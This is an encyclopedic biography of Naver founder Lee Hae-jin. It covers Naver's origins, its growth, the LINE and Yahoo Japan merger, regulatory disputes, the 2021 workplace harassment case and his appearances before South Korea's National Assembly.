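# Lee Hae-jin: from Samsung SDS engineer to founder and chair of Naver

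## Engineer, founder and board chair, 1967 to 2017

Lee Hae-jin is a South Korean computer engineer and businessman who founded Naver in 1999 and chairs its board. Naver runs the country's leading search engine and its largest portal, a website that gathers search, news, mail and other services on one front page. Lee chaired the board until 2017 and, according to KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025), became chair again in March 2025.

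### Education and Samsung SDS

Lee was born in Seoul on 22 June 1967. KoreaWho's short profile *Lee Hae-jin* lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Seoul National University and a master's in computer science from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST).

Lee almost certainly entered Seoul National University in 1986, although The Investor's *[DECODED] The men behind Naver's dizzying success* (2017) gives that as the year he graduated, alongside Kim Beom-su, who later became a business partner. Lee turned 19 in June 1986. A four-year degree begun that year would have ended around 1990, and two years at KAIST would then lead to 1992, when the same profile says both men joined Samsung SDS.

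Samsung SDS is the information technology arm of Samsung, the largest of South Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, or chaebols. Kim Beom-su's first job there was on a dial-up, text-only online communication service. He and Lee therefore spent the mid-1990s at a company with an early view of what people did online.

### From Web Glider to Naver.com

In 1997 Lee and three junior colleagues set up Web Glider, an in-house venture at Samsung SDS. In such a venture, a large company funds a small team to develop a business that may later become independent. This suits engineers without capital, because the company covers the costs while the team has nothing to sell. The Web Glider team built a search engine.

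Samsung SDS then let the project become a separate company, Naver.com (also written Navercom), on 2 June 1999, with Lee as chief executive. Fortune (2024) says Lee turned an internal Samsung project into an independent company. *'Naver DNA,' Which Fostered Korea's AI Ecosystem, Expands into Industry, Public Sector* (Lee and Yoon) traces Naver's later readiness to back very young technology firms to this origin, though the person it quotes in support is a Naver official.

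A change in investment rules probably shaped Naver's separation from Samsung SDS. Kim (2022), in *The rise and development of the platform economy in South Korea*, notes that from 1999 the government allowed chaebols to invest in venture businesses, provided they held less than 30% of the shares and were not the largest shareholder. Under that rule, Samsung SDS could keep only a minority holding in its former project.

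Most of the known early money came from elsewhere. *스타트업에 대한 역사적 고찰* (김 and 전, 2022), a conference paper on the first generation of Korean start-ups, reports that the investment firm KTIC invested 10 billion won on its own for 20% of Naver.com, which valued the company at 50 billion won.

Naver.com's second investor was Saerom, a software company whose stock market value had at one point passed 5 trillion won. Early in 2000, Saerom tried to buy both Naver.com and Daum, then the leading Korean portal, but the plan fell through after Bertelsmann, Daum's second-largest shareholder, opposed it. Naver.com remained independent, and Saerom still invested 25 billion won in it, more than twice what KTIC had paid in.

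### A crowded market with little to read

Naver.com entered a fast-growing market. Kim Kyung-Pil puts the number of internet users in South Korea at about 138,000 in 1994, 1.6 million in 1997, 3.1 million at the end of 1998 and more than 10 million in 1999.

The financial crisis of 1997 contributed a good deal to this. Several chaebols went bankrupt and the state had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. President Kim Dae-jung's government, which blamed the conglomerates' debts and poor governance, looked to small technology companies for jobs and growth. It put public money into venture funds, guaranteed loans and eased the conditions for joining KOSDAQ, a stock market for young companies that had opened in 1996. It also promoted broadband and cheap computers, and Seoul's apartment blocks made cabling quick. 김 and 전 add that the crisis moved both money and skilled people towards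 start-ups.

The Korean state left Yahoo free to compete, but it paid for much of the environment in which Yahoo's local competitors developed. This is in some tension with Fortune, which lists South Korea among the few countries where home-grown search engines outperform American ones without government intervention. The two accounts are compatible if "intervention" means shutting foreign rivals out.

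Naver.com was still a late entrant. Yahoo had opened its Korean business around the time of the crisis, and Lycos, another American search company, followed in 1999. Daum had offered free web mail since 1997 and had a million members by the end of 1998. In 1999 it added "cafés", online communities that anyone could start. (Kim Kyung-Pil calls Daum by its later name, Kakao.) According to 김 and 전, Naver also supplied the search engine for Daum, the portal it needed to overtake.

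Koreans strongly preferred to read in Korean, but there was little Korean on the web. None of these companies could solve that with better engineering, because a search engine can only find pages that already exist. Kim Kyung-Pil counts 8,045 addresses ending in .kr in December 1997 and 26,166 a year later, for an online population already in the millions.

### The merger with Hangame

Kim Beom-su had meanwhile left Samsung SDS, founded Hangame Communications in 1998 and opened its online game portal in December 1999. In 2000 Lee and Kim, his former colleague, merged their companies. The chronology of today's NHN, a game company descended from Hangame, dates the merger to April, as does Kim Kyung-Pil. Other accounts give July, perhaps because the legal steps took until then. The merged company adopted the name NHN in September 2001.

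The merger was important largely because of its timing. The American technology bubble burst in 2000, and KOSDAQ lost about 70% of its value that year. By 2001 venture capital investment had fallen below its 1999 level. A portal with many visitors and few sales could no longer count on raising more money from investors. Hangame had paying customers, mainly for online versions of card games such as poker and the Korean game Go-Stop. According to Kim Kyung-Pil, games brought in more than half of the merged company's sales in 2001.

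The amount of money is less certain. The Investor reports that games earned 1 billion won a day in the early years, which is too high for an average. According to Kim Kyung-Pil, the whole company's sales were about 62 million dollars in 2002, or roughly 200 million won a day at the exchange rate of the time. Even the 2005 sales of 300 million dollars come to less than 1 billion won a day. The Investor's figure may describe an exceptional day or a later period. The games' share of sales is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion that games paid for search while search earned little.

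In 2001 the company began selling advertisers places among the search results, and it later charged for each click. By 2007 these paid listings made up 53% of sales. NHN joined KOSDAQ in October 2002 and moved to KOSPI, the main Korean stock market, in November 2008.

The Investor gives Kim Beom-su much of the credit for keeping the young company solvent, but says his reputation suffered because critics saw him as a profiteer from online gambling. He left NHN in 2007 and went on to build Kakao, which became Naver's chief domestic rival.

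### Search technology and Knowledge iN

Lee Hae-jin also had help building Naver's mature search engine. Lee Joon-ho, an associate professor at Soongsil University, had already developed search technology for a rival portal, Empas. In 2000 he set up a company called Search Solution with money from Lee Hae-jin. Naver then took it over through a share swap, in 2001 according to The Investor and in 2000 according to 김 and 전.

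Lee Joon-ho specialised in natural-language search. According to ppss, people at the time searched with strings of keywords, so a user looking for a clinic had to type a place, an adjective and a noun. The new system accepted questions written as full sentences. In August 2000 Naver also began to show different kinds of result for one query on a single page, sorted by type. The Investor credits the natural-language technology with helping Naver become one of the top Korean portals.

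Korean web pages were still scarce, so Naver launched Knowledge iN, a service where users answer each other's questions and earn points for the best replies. According to NAVER (2022), it opened on 7 October 2002 and drew 300 million questions and 500 million answers from 32 million users over the following twenty years. Each exchange added Korean text to Naver's own site on a subject someone had asked about, and the search engine could show it to the next person with the same question. Yahoo opened a similar service, Yahoo! Answers, in 2005.

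Kim Kyung-Pil sees Knowledge iN as the solution to the content problem and as part of a wider pattern, in which Korean portals grew by copying the bulletin boards, chat rooms and clubs of the older telephone-line services and by giving visitors reasons to stay. Naver added blogs and its own communities in 2003, and by 2004 it had more than 26 million subscribers. While American companies concentrated on making search efficient, the Korean ones built communities first and turned to search once they had enough material of their own.

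This doesn't fit well with The Investor's account, in which gifted search engineers decide the outcome. Lee Joon-ho's technology came early enough to have mattered, but Naver bought First Snow, another search start-up, too late for its technology to explain how Naver reached first place. The purchase was in 2006, and market watchers cited by The Investor thought that Naver's search business took off only afterwards. But according to Fortune, Naver had passed Daum by the mid-2000s, and Kim Kyung-Pil's figures give Naver 40.9% of all Korean portal sales in 2005. First Snow's technology may still have helped Naver stay in first place.

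KoreaWho credits Lee Hae-jin with using the success of Knowledge iN to make NHN the leading portal. This credits his strategy, which is a more modest claim than saying he invented the service. It also fits his other decisions in these years, when he repeatedly found people who had what Naver lacked and brought them in, usually by buying or merging with their companies.

### Chief executive, strategist, board chair

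Lee was chief executive of Naver.com from 1999, and then chief strategy officer and board chair of the merged company. KoreaWho gives no starting year for either later post, but it lists both under NHN, so neither can have begun before the merger in 2000.

A board chair leads the board of directors, which appoints and oversees management. At Naver, the chair is separate from the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. Lee nevertheless remained closely involved in the business while he was chair. The Investor, in a profile from that time, attributes Naver's success partly to his micromanagement and says few people at the company would dare to confront him.

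### Japan, First Snow and LINE

The company expanded abroad almost immediately. LY Corporation's *History*, the chronology of LINE's successor company, begins with Hangame Japan, which the Korean parent established in September 2000 and which opened a game portal that November. A Japanese version of the Naver portal followed in 2001. The games business lasted, but the Naver portal struggled for years, and the company closed it in 2005. In the United States, the company opened a subsidiary in July 2005 and, in May 2007, a game site called ijji.com, which it later sold.

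Naver bought First Snow, a start-up less than six months old, for 35 billion won in June 2006 as part of its plan for a second attempt in Japan. First Snow had attracted attention with Snow Rank, a search engine that put the most relevant results first, and Google had also wanted the company. According to The Investor, Lee promised the First Snow team that Naver would enter the world market. Jang Byung-kyu, then First Snow's chief executive, recalled that management had assured them Naver would keep trying abroad however often it failed.

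One of Snow Rank's main developers was Shin Jung-ho. In November 2007, NHN's Japanese subsidiary, formerly Hangame Japan, founded a new Naver Japan with Shin as its head. Like its predecessor, the new search service did not make the company well known in Japan. NHN's subsidiary also bought livedoor, a Japanese internet company, in May 2010, and by January 2012 it had combined all three businesses.

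The messaging app LINE succeeded. It appeared on 23 June 2011, three months after the Great East Japan Earthquake, and LY Corporation connects it with the days when people could not reach their families and friends. At first it could only send text. In October 2011 it added free calls and stickers, large cartoon pictures that users send in place of words, and it spread quickly among young people in Japan and then in Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Games followed in November 2012, and users had downloaded them 100 million times by March 2013. LINE passed 300 million subscribers in 2013.

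The chronology names no inventor of LINE. The Investor credits Shin with a key role in building the messenger business in Japan and elsewhere, and in preparing its stock market listing. The case for crediting Lee rests on the earlier purchase that brought Shin to Naver and the decision to return to Japan, where the company had already failed once. In 2022, Kim Kyung-Pil still regarded LINE in Japan as the one great exception to the Korean portals' failures abroad, which suggests that persistence alone did not guarantee success.

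In 2013 the company undid the merger that had sustained it in its early years. The game business became NHN Entertainment, with Lee Joon-ho as chair, and the remaining company took back the name Naver. In April of that year the Japanese subsidiary, originally called Hangame Japan, became LINE Corporation, and its games went to a separate company.

The owners separated their shareholdings soon afterwards. ppss reports that Naver sold its entire 9.54% of NHN Entertainment to Lee Joon-ho for 115.8 billion won. Lee Hae-jin sold him a further 3.64% for 44.2 billion won and kept only 1% of the games business that had once funded the search engine. Lee Joon-ho raised about 280 billion won by selling part of his own stake in Naver.

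By 2015 Naver had annual revenue of 3.3 trillion won and an operating profit of 760 billion won, and The Investor ranked it among South Korea's ten largest companies by market value. LINE, which Naver then owned outright, had about 600 million subscribers by the first half of 2016, behind only WhatsApp and China's WeChat. In July 2016, five years after the app's release, LINE Corporation listed its shares in New York and Tokyo at the same time. The following year Lee gave up the chair to become Global Investment Officer, responsible for Naver's business and investments overseas.

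## Global Investment Officer, 2017 to 2025

Lee resigned as Naver's board chair in March 2017 and, according to The Korea Times (2025), left the board in 2018. He stayed with the company as Global Investment Officer (GIO) until March 2025, when he returned to the board. Reports of his return differ on how long he had been away because they count from different dates. The Korea Herald's *Naver founder Lee Hae-jin returns to board, aims to drive AI growth* (2025) counts eight years from his resignation as chair, while counting from his departure from the board gives seven.

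The stated reason for the change was expansion in Europe and the United States. Telecompaper's *Naver appoints chairman, CEO* (2017) mentions start-up investment in Europe in particular. Byun Dae-gyu, who also chaired the set-top box maker Humax, succeeded Lee as chair and was the first person from outside Naver to hold the post. Han Seong-sook, who became South Korea's prime minister in July 2026, replaced Kim Sang-hun as chief executive. Lee and Kim had announced in October 2016 that they would step down (Mobile World Live, 2017).

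### The Fair Trade Commission names Lee

Five months after giving up the chair, Lee was arguing with the competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, about whether he still controlled Naver. South Korean law requires business groups with more than 5 trillion won in assets to disclose much more than other companies about their ownership and internal dealings. For each group, the commission names a "same person", the legal term for the company or individual that controls the group in practice. If it names an individual, the companies of close relatives may count as part of the group, and the commission holds that individual responsible for the group's yearly filings.

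Naver was close to the threshold in August 2017. Lee, along with Naver's finance chief and head of legal affairs, met officials at the commission, including its chair, Kim Sang-jo. He asked them to name Naver itself, which would have made the group "ownerless". The Nation's *Naver founder seeks ‘ownerless’ company designation* (2017) puts his stake at 4.6%, against 10.5% for the National Pension Service, the state pension fund. Naver also argued that its structure was transparent, its chief executive was elected, and Lee had formally left top management.

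That last argument was weaker than it sounded, because Lee was still a director when he made the request. He had given up only the chair the year before, although The Nation says he had resigned from the board. The request also had little precedent, since the commission had until then granted ownerless status only to companies such as KT and Posco, which had begun under public ownership. Investors widely regarded Lee as Naver's effective owner, with a strong say in its direction and choice of senior executives.

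The commission rejected the request and named Lee. Hong Dae-sik, a law professor at Sogang University, explains the rules in a paper on the governance of companies that grew from start-ups. A person controls a company if they are its largest shareholder and hold at least 30% of its shares, or if they exercise a dominant influence over its management. Lee held far less than 30%, so the commission must have relied on the second test.

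Hong thinks the system is badly designed. He argues that the law doesn't define the "same person" and that its reasoning is circular, because the same person is whoever has control and control is whatever the same person has. He also says there is no clear way to appeal. He would drop the concept and treat Naver as the controlling company, since its founder owns shares only at the top of the group. Yoon Chang-hyun, a conservative lawmaker, similarly complained at a 2022 seminar that the commission had forced the designation on a founder with a stake of about 4%, as Lee Ji-eun reported in *Lee Hae-jin pushes forward, Kim Beom-seok holds back*. Both men's objections are to the rule, and they don't settle whether Lee Hae-jin had the influence it was meant to catch.

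The commission at first also counted the Humax companies as part of the Naver group because Byun was a Naver director, even though they had no business link to Naver. Naver won a court suspension in November 2017, and the government changed the rule the following April.

### The case over incomplete filings

In February 2020 the commission asked prosecutors to investigate Lee over a 2015 filing, made two years before the designation. Joo Sang-don of The Asia Business Daily (2020) reports that the filing left out 20 affiliated companies. Lee owned all of one, Jieum, and a relative owned half of another, Hwaeum. Naver had invested directly in two more, and the other 16 belonged to executives of a non-profit that Naver had funded.

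The commission believed that Lee had left them out on purpose, to avoid being recognised as the person in control. Its evidence was circumstantial. Lee's personal seal was on the filing's cover and confirmation page, he had attended a shareholders' meeting of his own company shortly before the filing, and he regularly received reports on that company's business. The commission also found eight companies missing from the 2017 and 2018 filings, but it issued only warnings for those.

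Naver blamed a clerk's mistake. According to Lee Jin-gyu (2020), also of The Asia Business Daily, the company argued that the group had been too small in 2015 for any designation, so staff had prepared the data in a simplified form and had no motive to hide anything. The asset figures only partly support this. When Naver filed, the group had 5.6 trillion won in assets, above the threshold. This fell to 3.4 trillion immediately afterwards, when NHN Entertainment, the former games business, left the group for regulatory purposes.

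Prosecutors closed the case in March 2020 without charges. Cho (2020) reports in *Prosecutors Close Investigation, No Charges Against Naver's Lee Hae-jin for 'Subsidiary Omission'* that they found it hard to establish intent by either Lee or the employees who had prepared the filing. The omissions were real, however, and the designation stood. That September the commission published clearer rules on when it would refer such cases. Under these rules, it files a complaint if it judges that someone submitted the data knowing it might be illegal (Moon, 2020, *Fair Trade Commission Reflects on Naver's Lesson*).

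### Investments in Europe and North America

Naver set up a Paris subsidiary, Naver France, in June 2017 to invest in the European market. By the end of 2018, the subsidiary had assets of about 305 billion won, according to Naver's 2018 business report. Naver's largest purchases came later, in North America. It bought Wattpad, a Canadian site for user-written stories, for 600 million dollars in 2021 and Poshmark, an American marketplace for second-hand clothes, for 1.2 billion dollars in 2023, according to Fortune's *The CEO leading ‘Korea’s Google’ in its battle against Big Tech* (Gordon, 2024).

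Wattpad and Poshmark both fitted businesses Naver already had. Wattpad's novels complemented Webtoon, Naver's online comics service, and Poshmark added to its shopping business. This matches the approach Lee described to employees on 25 February 2021, when he said that he always preferred strategic investments to financial ones, according to Bu's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "Internal Sharing of Global Challenge Strategy in 2 Weeks"* (2021).

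Lee's role in these deals is less clear. In a later letter to shareholders, Naver's chief executive listed Wattpad and Poshmark among the projects on which Lee gave "strategic insight and counsel". But according to Naver's announcement of its new management (2021), Kim Nam-sun, then its head of acquisitions, led the Wattpad purchase. Lee probably helped choose the direction and the targets while others negotiated.

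### LINE, Yahoo Japan and A Holdings

Lee's biggest undertaking as GIO was the merger of LINE with its Japanese rival Z Holdings, the SoftBank company that ran Yahoo Japan. The two companies agreed to it in principle in November 2019 and completed it on 1 March 2021. LINE (2021) described the result as one of Japan's largest internet companies, with 23,000 employees, more than 200 services and over 300 million users in total.

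LINE Corporation moved its operating business into a separate company, which Z Holdings acquired through a share exchange. The old LINE Corporation then renamed itself A Holdings and became a holding company. SoftBank and Naver each took half of A Holdings, which took 65.3% of the enlarged Z Holdings, so Naver's indirect share of the business was about a third.

SoftBank and Naver owned A Holdings equally, but SoftBank had more control over it. SoftBank's *Notice Concerning Name Change and Structure of Strategic Holding Company* (2021), issued jointly with Naver, states that A Holdings would be a consolidated subsidiary of SoftBank, meaning that SoftBank includes the whole company in its accounts. Two of the five directors came from SoftBank's management, and SoftBank had also invited the one outside director. Gordon's description of Naver as having a controlling stake in LINE and Yahoo Japan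 is therefore overstated.

Lee became "Chairperson of the Company" and a representative director of A Holdings, with legal power to act for it, but Ken Miyauchi of SoftBank, who was also its president, chaired the board. Kim Jae-heun (2021), in *Naver, SoftBank to launch A Holdings in Japan next month*, reports that Lee was originally going to chair the board as well but offered the position to Miyauchi to help the two companies work together.

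The merger turned LINE from a company that Naver controlled into one that it shared. The Japanese holding still made up 45% of the book value of Naver's consolidated assets in March 2023.

### Pressure from the Japanese government

That holding came under threat after a data leak in November 2023. Attackers broke into Naver Cloud, Naver's computing subsidiary, and personal information leaked from LY Corporation (formerly Z Holdings) because the two companies still shared some internal systems.

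Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications responded on 5 March 2024 with administrative guidance, a formal request that companies in Japan rarely ignore. The ministry said that LY Corporation relied too heavily on Naver and had weak security, and it asked for a review of the "capital relationship with Naver", according to The Asia Business Daily (2024). It was concerned that LY Corporation had to supervise Naver as a contractor while Naver was also one of its main owners. In a second round of guidance on 16 April, the ministry told the company to speed up its review of security across the group, including the parent company.

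Many in South Korea could read this as a demand that Naver sell. The Japanese government was more cautious in public. In May its chief spokesman, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said there were various ways to review security governance and that the important thing was to manage the contractor properly, The Asia Business Daily reported.

LY Corporation answered the ministry on 1 July 2024. It had asked SoftBank and Naver to review their shareholdings, and both had concluded that a change was difficult in the short term, though talks would continue. LY Corporation said it would instead finish separating its networks from Naver's by March 2026, nine months earlier than planned, and end its outsourcing to Naver and Naver Cloud during 2025.

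So far Naver has lost much of its operating role but kept its shares. KoreaWho's August 2025 profile still describes A Holdings as a joint venture of Naver and SoftBank, with Lee as its chair. LY Corporation's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence in Accordance with MIC’s Administrative Guidance* (2026), last updated in July, reports on the separation from Naver Cloud and the other security measures.

### The 2021 workplace crisis

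On 25 May 2021 a Naver employee in his forties, who worked on the company's maps, died by suicide. He left a note that reportedly described stress at work.

Naver's union published its own preliminary findings on 7 June. It alleged that the man's direct superior, an executive, had abused him verbally and physically, overloaded him with work and threatened his job, pay and stock options. The union also said that an employee had questioned the executive's promotion at a meeting with Lee and Han earlier that year, and that a personnel executive had replied that the company had its own checks and then gone ahead with the promotion. Naver declined to comment at the time, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Union says overwork, bullying doomed Naver worker* (2021).

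Two investigations then confirmed part of this. Naver's risk management committee found on 25 June that some executives had harassed staff. Naver dismissed the executive at the centre of the case. Choi In-hyuk resigned as Naver's chief operating officer but remained head of Naver Financial, which angered the union. *MSCI cuts Naver's ESG score after bullying incident* (Park, 2021) describes Choi as one of Lee's closest friends and reports claims that he had pushed through the executive's rehiring in 2019 over employees' objections.

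On 27 July the labour ministry published the results of a special inspection, which found that the superior had repeatedly insulted the man, deliberately shut him out of decisions and put him under excessive pressure, and that this was illegal workplace harassment. It also found that Naver had known of complaints and failed to investigate. Moon (2021), in *Ministry of Employment*, reports a staff survey in which 52.7% of 1,982 employees said they had experienced harassment in the previous six months. Only 6.9% of them had reported it to a superior or a company counselling service. The inspectors also found about 8.67 billion won in unpaid overtime, night and holiday pay over three years, and the ministry referred the violations to prosecutors.

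Naver disputed the finding that management had known and done nothing, but apologised again to the family. The findings Moon describes concern Naver as an employer and don't settle the union's claim about the meeting with Lee.

Lee had written to all staff on 30 June, five weeks after the death. He said that he, as founder, and the management bore the greatest responsibility, and that disciplining one or two people would not solve a problem in the company's whole culture. He supported the board's proposal to give authority to more people and bring in younger leaders by the end of the year. He also said he needed to step back and reflect, but *Naver's Lee Hae-jin Apologizes for Employee Death* (Bu, 2021) notes that he gave no specific plans for his own position. He stayed in the role for almost four more years.

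### A new chief executive and the question of control

Han stepped down as chief executive well before her term was due to end in March 2023. In November 2021 the board nominated Choi Soo-yeon, a 40-year-old lawyer who had worked at the company from 2005 to 2009 and returned in 2019, and she took over in March 2022. Choi reintroduced remote work and told shareholders that restoring the company's culture was her most urgent task. In September 2022 a second employee died by suicide while on maternity leave. Her family later alleged mistreatment at work, but a Naver spokesperson told Gordon that an internal investigation had found no evidence of harassment and that the labour ministry could not confirm the claim.

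KED Global's *Millennial tapped to head online giant Naver* (2021) reports that Choi, the younger leader Lee had called for, had led Naver's global expansion under him since 2019.

In May 2023 Choi defended Naver's governance in its *Letter to shareholders* (2023). She wrote that Lee owned less than 4% of the company and had no "nominal or de facto control" over it. He and his family, she said, held no shares in its unlisted affiliates and did no private business with the group. She added that five of the seven directors, including Byun, were independent, and that the board and the managers it appointed had final authority.

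These facts are good evidence that Lee could not outvote the board or run Naver as a family business. They are weaker evidence about his informal influence, which was the point in dispute in 2017. Lee had no seat on the board in 2021, yet he wrote to every employee about the coming change of management and accepted the greatest responsibility for what had gone wrong. In August 2024, KoreaWho still called him the company's de facto leader.

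## Lee's public appearances and silences up to 2024

### The "reclusive" label

The Korean press often calls Lee a "reclusive manager". A 2020 column in the newspaper Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily in English) gives the usual reason, which is that Lee rarely went to outside events before October 2017, when lawmakers questioned him at a parliamentary audit. In these yearly audits, committees of South Korea's National Assembly question ministries and summon witnesses, including business leaders. It was the first time Lee had testified at one, 18 years after Naver was founded.

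The label "recluse" fits Lee's dealings with the public much better than his dealings with Naver, where The Investor's profile describes him as a micromanager. His critics in parliament were irritated that he was so involved in the company but rarely appeared in public.

### The audit of October 2017

Shortly before the audit, Naver admitted that it had moved an article off its main sports news page at the request of the K League, South Korea's professional football league. The article criticised the league. Critics had long suspected Naver of interference, and Daum News' *Naver founder faces heavy scrutiny over portal's news manipulation, influence* (2017), a Korea Herald report, calls this the first confirmed case of news manipulation by the portal. Naver handled nearly 70% of Korean searches for news and media, so where it placed an article affected how many people read it.

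Lee appeared on Monday 30 October at the audit of the science ministry. He called the removal a serious matter and said, "I sincerely apologize." Beyond the football case, lawmakers accused Naver of rigging its pages to control which news people saw, and they asked whether the portal was neutral and whether it needed stricter regulation.

Members of the Liberty Korea Party, the conservative opposition, were especially harsh. According to Asia Economy, Min Kyung-wook told Naver to give up its news service, and Kim Jung-jae attacked the "skewed" comments that readers left on portals. The columnist says the party was venting because it was in disarray after the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye. That may explain the tone, but Naver itself had confirmed the K League case.

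Lee passed most of the questions to Han Seong-sook, then Naver's chief executive, and to the managers responsible for the Korean business. He would not say how Naver should reform its handling of news, only that the right solution would take time and consultation. He argued that Naver was not a traditional news company because it produced no news of its own. This was true, but the complaint was about how Naver selected and arranged other people's articles.

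He also said Naver would be open to publishing the algorithm that arranged its news, provided there were safeguards against abuse. This was his most concrete offer that day, but it would have done little about the K League case if an employee had moved the article by hand.

Lawmakers also objected to "power link", the service that sells advertisers places at the top of Naver's search results. They said that Naver did not always label these clearly as advertisements and that the service gave it enormous marketing power. Lee replied that every search engine in the world, including Google, sold such advertisements. He added that Google had about 90% of the global internet advertising market, while Naver had about 70% of web search in South Korea, and told the lawmakers to look at the internet from the perspective of the global market. His figures compared advertising with search, and Google's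 global share would not have helped a Korean shop that had to buy its advertising from Naver.

The next day he faced questions about small businesses at the audit of the Fair Trade Commission. He had met its chair, Kim Sang-jo, in August to argue that he did not control Naver, and deferring to Han on how Naver ran its services was at least consistent with that argument. The commission was investigating whether Naver gave top places in its shopping results to online shops that accepted only Naver Pay, its own payment service. Kim said the industry kept complaining about Naver's dominance, but he also wanted any new regulation to be rational and to take account of its long-term effects.

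### 2018 and the failed summons of 2020

Lee returned to the audit in October 2018. *Naver founder to be summoned to National Assembly audit*, a 2021 Korea Times article by Park, includes a file photograph of him testifying that month. The Asia Economy columnist wrongly calls the 2017 audit Lee's last public appearance, though the same column mentions his return the following year. The fairness of Naver's news was still at issue, and the columnist says the two audits left the company with the problem of how to settle it.

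Naver responded by taking people out of news selection. In September 2018 it introduced AiRS, which selects news by algorithm, and by 2020 the company was saying that its news was "absolutely not" biased. The columnist only partly accepted this, because an algorithm can learn a bias from its data. Amazon's recruitment software, for example, scored men above women after training on ten years of mostly male applications. Any arrangement of the news will also leave some politicians feeling that they have lost out.

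Lee was not on the witness list in 2020, but the opposition, by then called the People Power Party, tried hard to add him. The Fair Trade Commission had just fined Naver over changes to its shopping algorithm. At the science committee's audit on 7 October, Park Sung-joong, who led the party's members on the committee, said the fine had proved the opposition's suspicions. He wanted an investigation of Naver's trade practices, news arrangement and handling of search terms. His colleague Heo Eun-ah asked how anyone could check the algorithm without the person involved being present (Lee Jin-gyu, 2020, *Lee Hae-jin, Come Out*). Her question assumed that Lee was that person, which Naver had disputed for three years.

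Park Sung-joong more specifically accused Lee of breaking promises he made in 2017 and 2018 to move news editing outside the company for public verification and to let an advisory committee check it. In The Korea Herald's account of the first hearing, Lee was much more careful, making a conditional offer on the algorithm and no commitment on wider reform. He may have gone further at another point in the hearing, or in 2018. Whatever Lee promised, AiRS fell short of what Park described, because it replaced Naver's editors with Naver's software and gave outsiders no new way to check the result.

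A week later ten of the party's lawmakers went to Naver's headquarters to repeat the demand and met Han. Lee Jin-gyu's *People Power Party Lawmakers Meet Han Seong-sook* reports that Naver indicated it could show its search algorithm to a group of experts it trusted, but that Han took no position on whether Lee would testify. One of the visitors was Yoon Chang-hyun, who later objected to the Fair Trade Commission's designation of Lee. That objection is hard to reconcile with the demand that Lee testify, because a founder who does not control the company has much less to answer for.

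The demand to summon Lee in 2020 failed because the two parties could not agree on it. Asia Economy's *This Year Again, Naver and Kakao Are the Targets*, published before the 2023 audits, lists 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022 as the years in which the National Assembly summoned him. He was therefore absent in 2020 because the Assembly had not summoned him.

The ruling Democratic Party's motives were also open to question. In September 2020, press photographers had caught one of its lawmakers, former Naver vice president Yoon Young-chan, messaging his aides about how Daum, by then Kakao's portal, had placed a story. He told them to protest strongly to Kakao and have its people come in. The opposition took this as evidence that the government's side pressured the portals.

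### 2021: two audits, two witnesses

Lee nearly escaped the audits of 2021 as well. Park reported beforehand that he had "managed so far to avoid being summoned". The committee overseeing the Fair Trade Commission had called Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, and the heads of two other online companies, but not Lee. Democratic Party members of the science committee were wary of public criticism for summoning entrepreneurs. Lawmakers were close to calling Lee to a separate audit on financial regulation to ask how Naver protected customers of its financial services. They already had Han in mind as a substitute in case Lee went abroad.

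The labour committee also summoned Han over the employee's death in May. According to Moon (2021), in *Han Seong-sook bows her head over 'workplace bullying' controversy*, she apologised on 6 October to the family and to Naver's staff and said that the company had to change everything that needed changing. Lee had written in an e-mail to staff that June that his belief in the culture they had built was "collapsing", according to Bu, but Han was the one who answered for that culture in parliament.

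The science committee reversed its position on 14 October and summoned Lee and Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, for 21 October, after Park Sung-joong apologised to Yoon Young-chan and Yoon accepted. Park had earlier asked whether the Democratic Party had "something shady" going on with Naver and Kakao that kept it from calling them. According to Kang's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin and Kakao's Kim Beom-su Summoned Again*, the request was prompted by the portals' algorithms and their treatment of small content companies.

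Choi confirms in *Naver GIO Lee Hae-jin to Attend National Assembly Audit* that Lee did attend an audit that year. He and Kim Beom-su faced what became known as the "platform audit", which focused on the fees platforms charge and their expansion into local businesses' markets. The session on 21 October was due to be Kim's third of the year, according to Kang in *Naver's Lee Hae-jin and Kakao's Kim Beom-su to Appear Side by Side*.

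### 2022: fifteen short answers

In October 2022 a fire at SK C&C's data centre in Pangyo knocked out many of Kakao's services and some of Naver's. The science committee summoned Lee for 24 October, along with Kim Beom-su, the chief executives of Kakao and Naver, and the chairman of the SK group.

Another committee had already called Lee to appear on 21 October. It wanted to know whether Naver had provided the support for small businesses that it promised in a 2014 settlement with the Fair Trade Commission. The settlement closed the case without a ruling on whether Naver had broken the law.

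Lee was in the building from around 2 p.m. on 24 October until the session closed at 11:40 p.m. He answered 15 times, for about ten seconds on average. In *Choi Tae-won, Kim Beom-su, Lee Hae-jin and Other Business Leaders Summoned*, Choi and Kang added about nine hours of waiting to three minutes of speaking to get the figure that people remember, "nine hours and three minutes".

His longest statement, of just over a minute, was an apology for the disruption and a promise of thorough inspections. The committee's chair had asked the main witnesses for one before questioning began. Lawmakers then asked whether Naver had disaster guidelines, whether it ran recovery tests at its Chuncheon data centre and whether it kept better backups than Kakao. Choi and Kang point out that operational staff could have answered all these questions. On Naver's market power, Lee said little except that the company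 would act responsibly and put users first. When one lawmaker moved on to Naver's sponsorship of the football club Seongnam FC, the chair stopped him because the subject had nothing to do with the outage.

It would be unfair to hold those three minutes against Lee. The audit was suspended almost at once that day because the parties were fighting over a prosecutors' search of the Democratic Party's offices, and the witnesses received little attention. Choi Soo-yeon, by then Naver's chief executive, answered only three times.

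In 2023, some lawmakers wanted to call both founders back, this time over fake news on the portals. Asia Economy reported concern that the audits, meant to review the government's work, were becoming a way to discipline companies. It also noted that foreign companies had it much easier. The head of Google Korea had appeared in 2022 and repeatedly told lawmakers that he would check, and many foreign executives stayed away, saying they lived overseas.

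### Occasions of his own choosing

Lee spoke more freely to his employees. Since 2019 Naver has held "Companion Day" meetings, where management and staff discuss the company's direction. On 25 February 2021, during a dispute over bonuses, more than 3,000 people watched one on the company's internal system. Kang and Boo, in *Naver's Lee Hae-jin Calms Bonus Controversy with 'Stock Options'*, report that Han explained the pay policy while Lee talked about the stock options that Naver had granted to all staff each year since 2019. Employees would soon be able to exercise the first of these, at a profit of around 19 million won each. Lee said one of the year's real joys was that employees could at last share in the value they had created, as shareholders already did.

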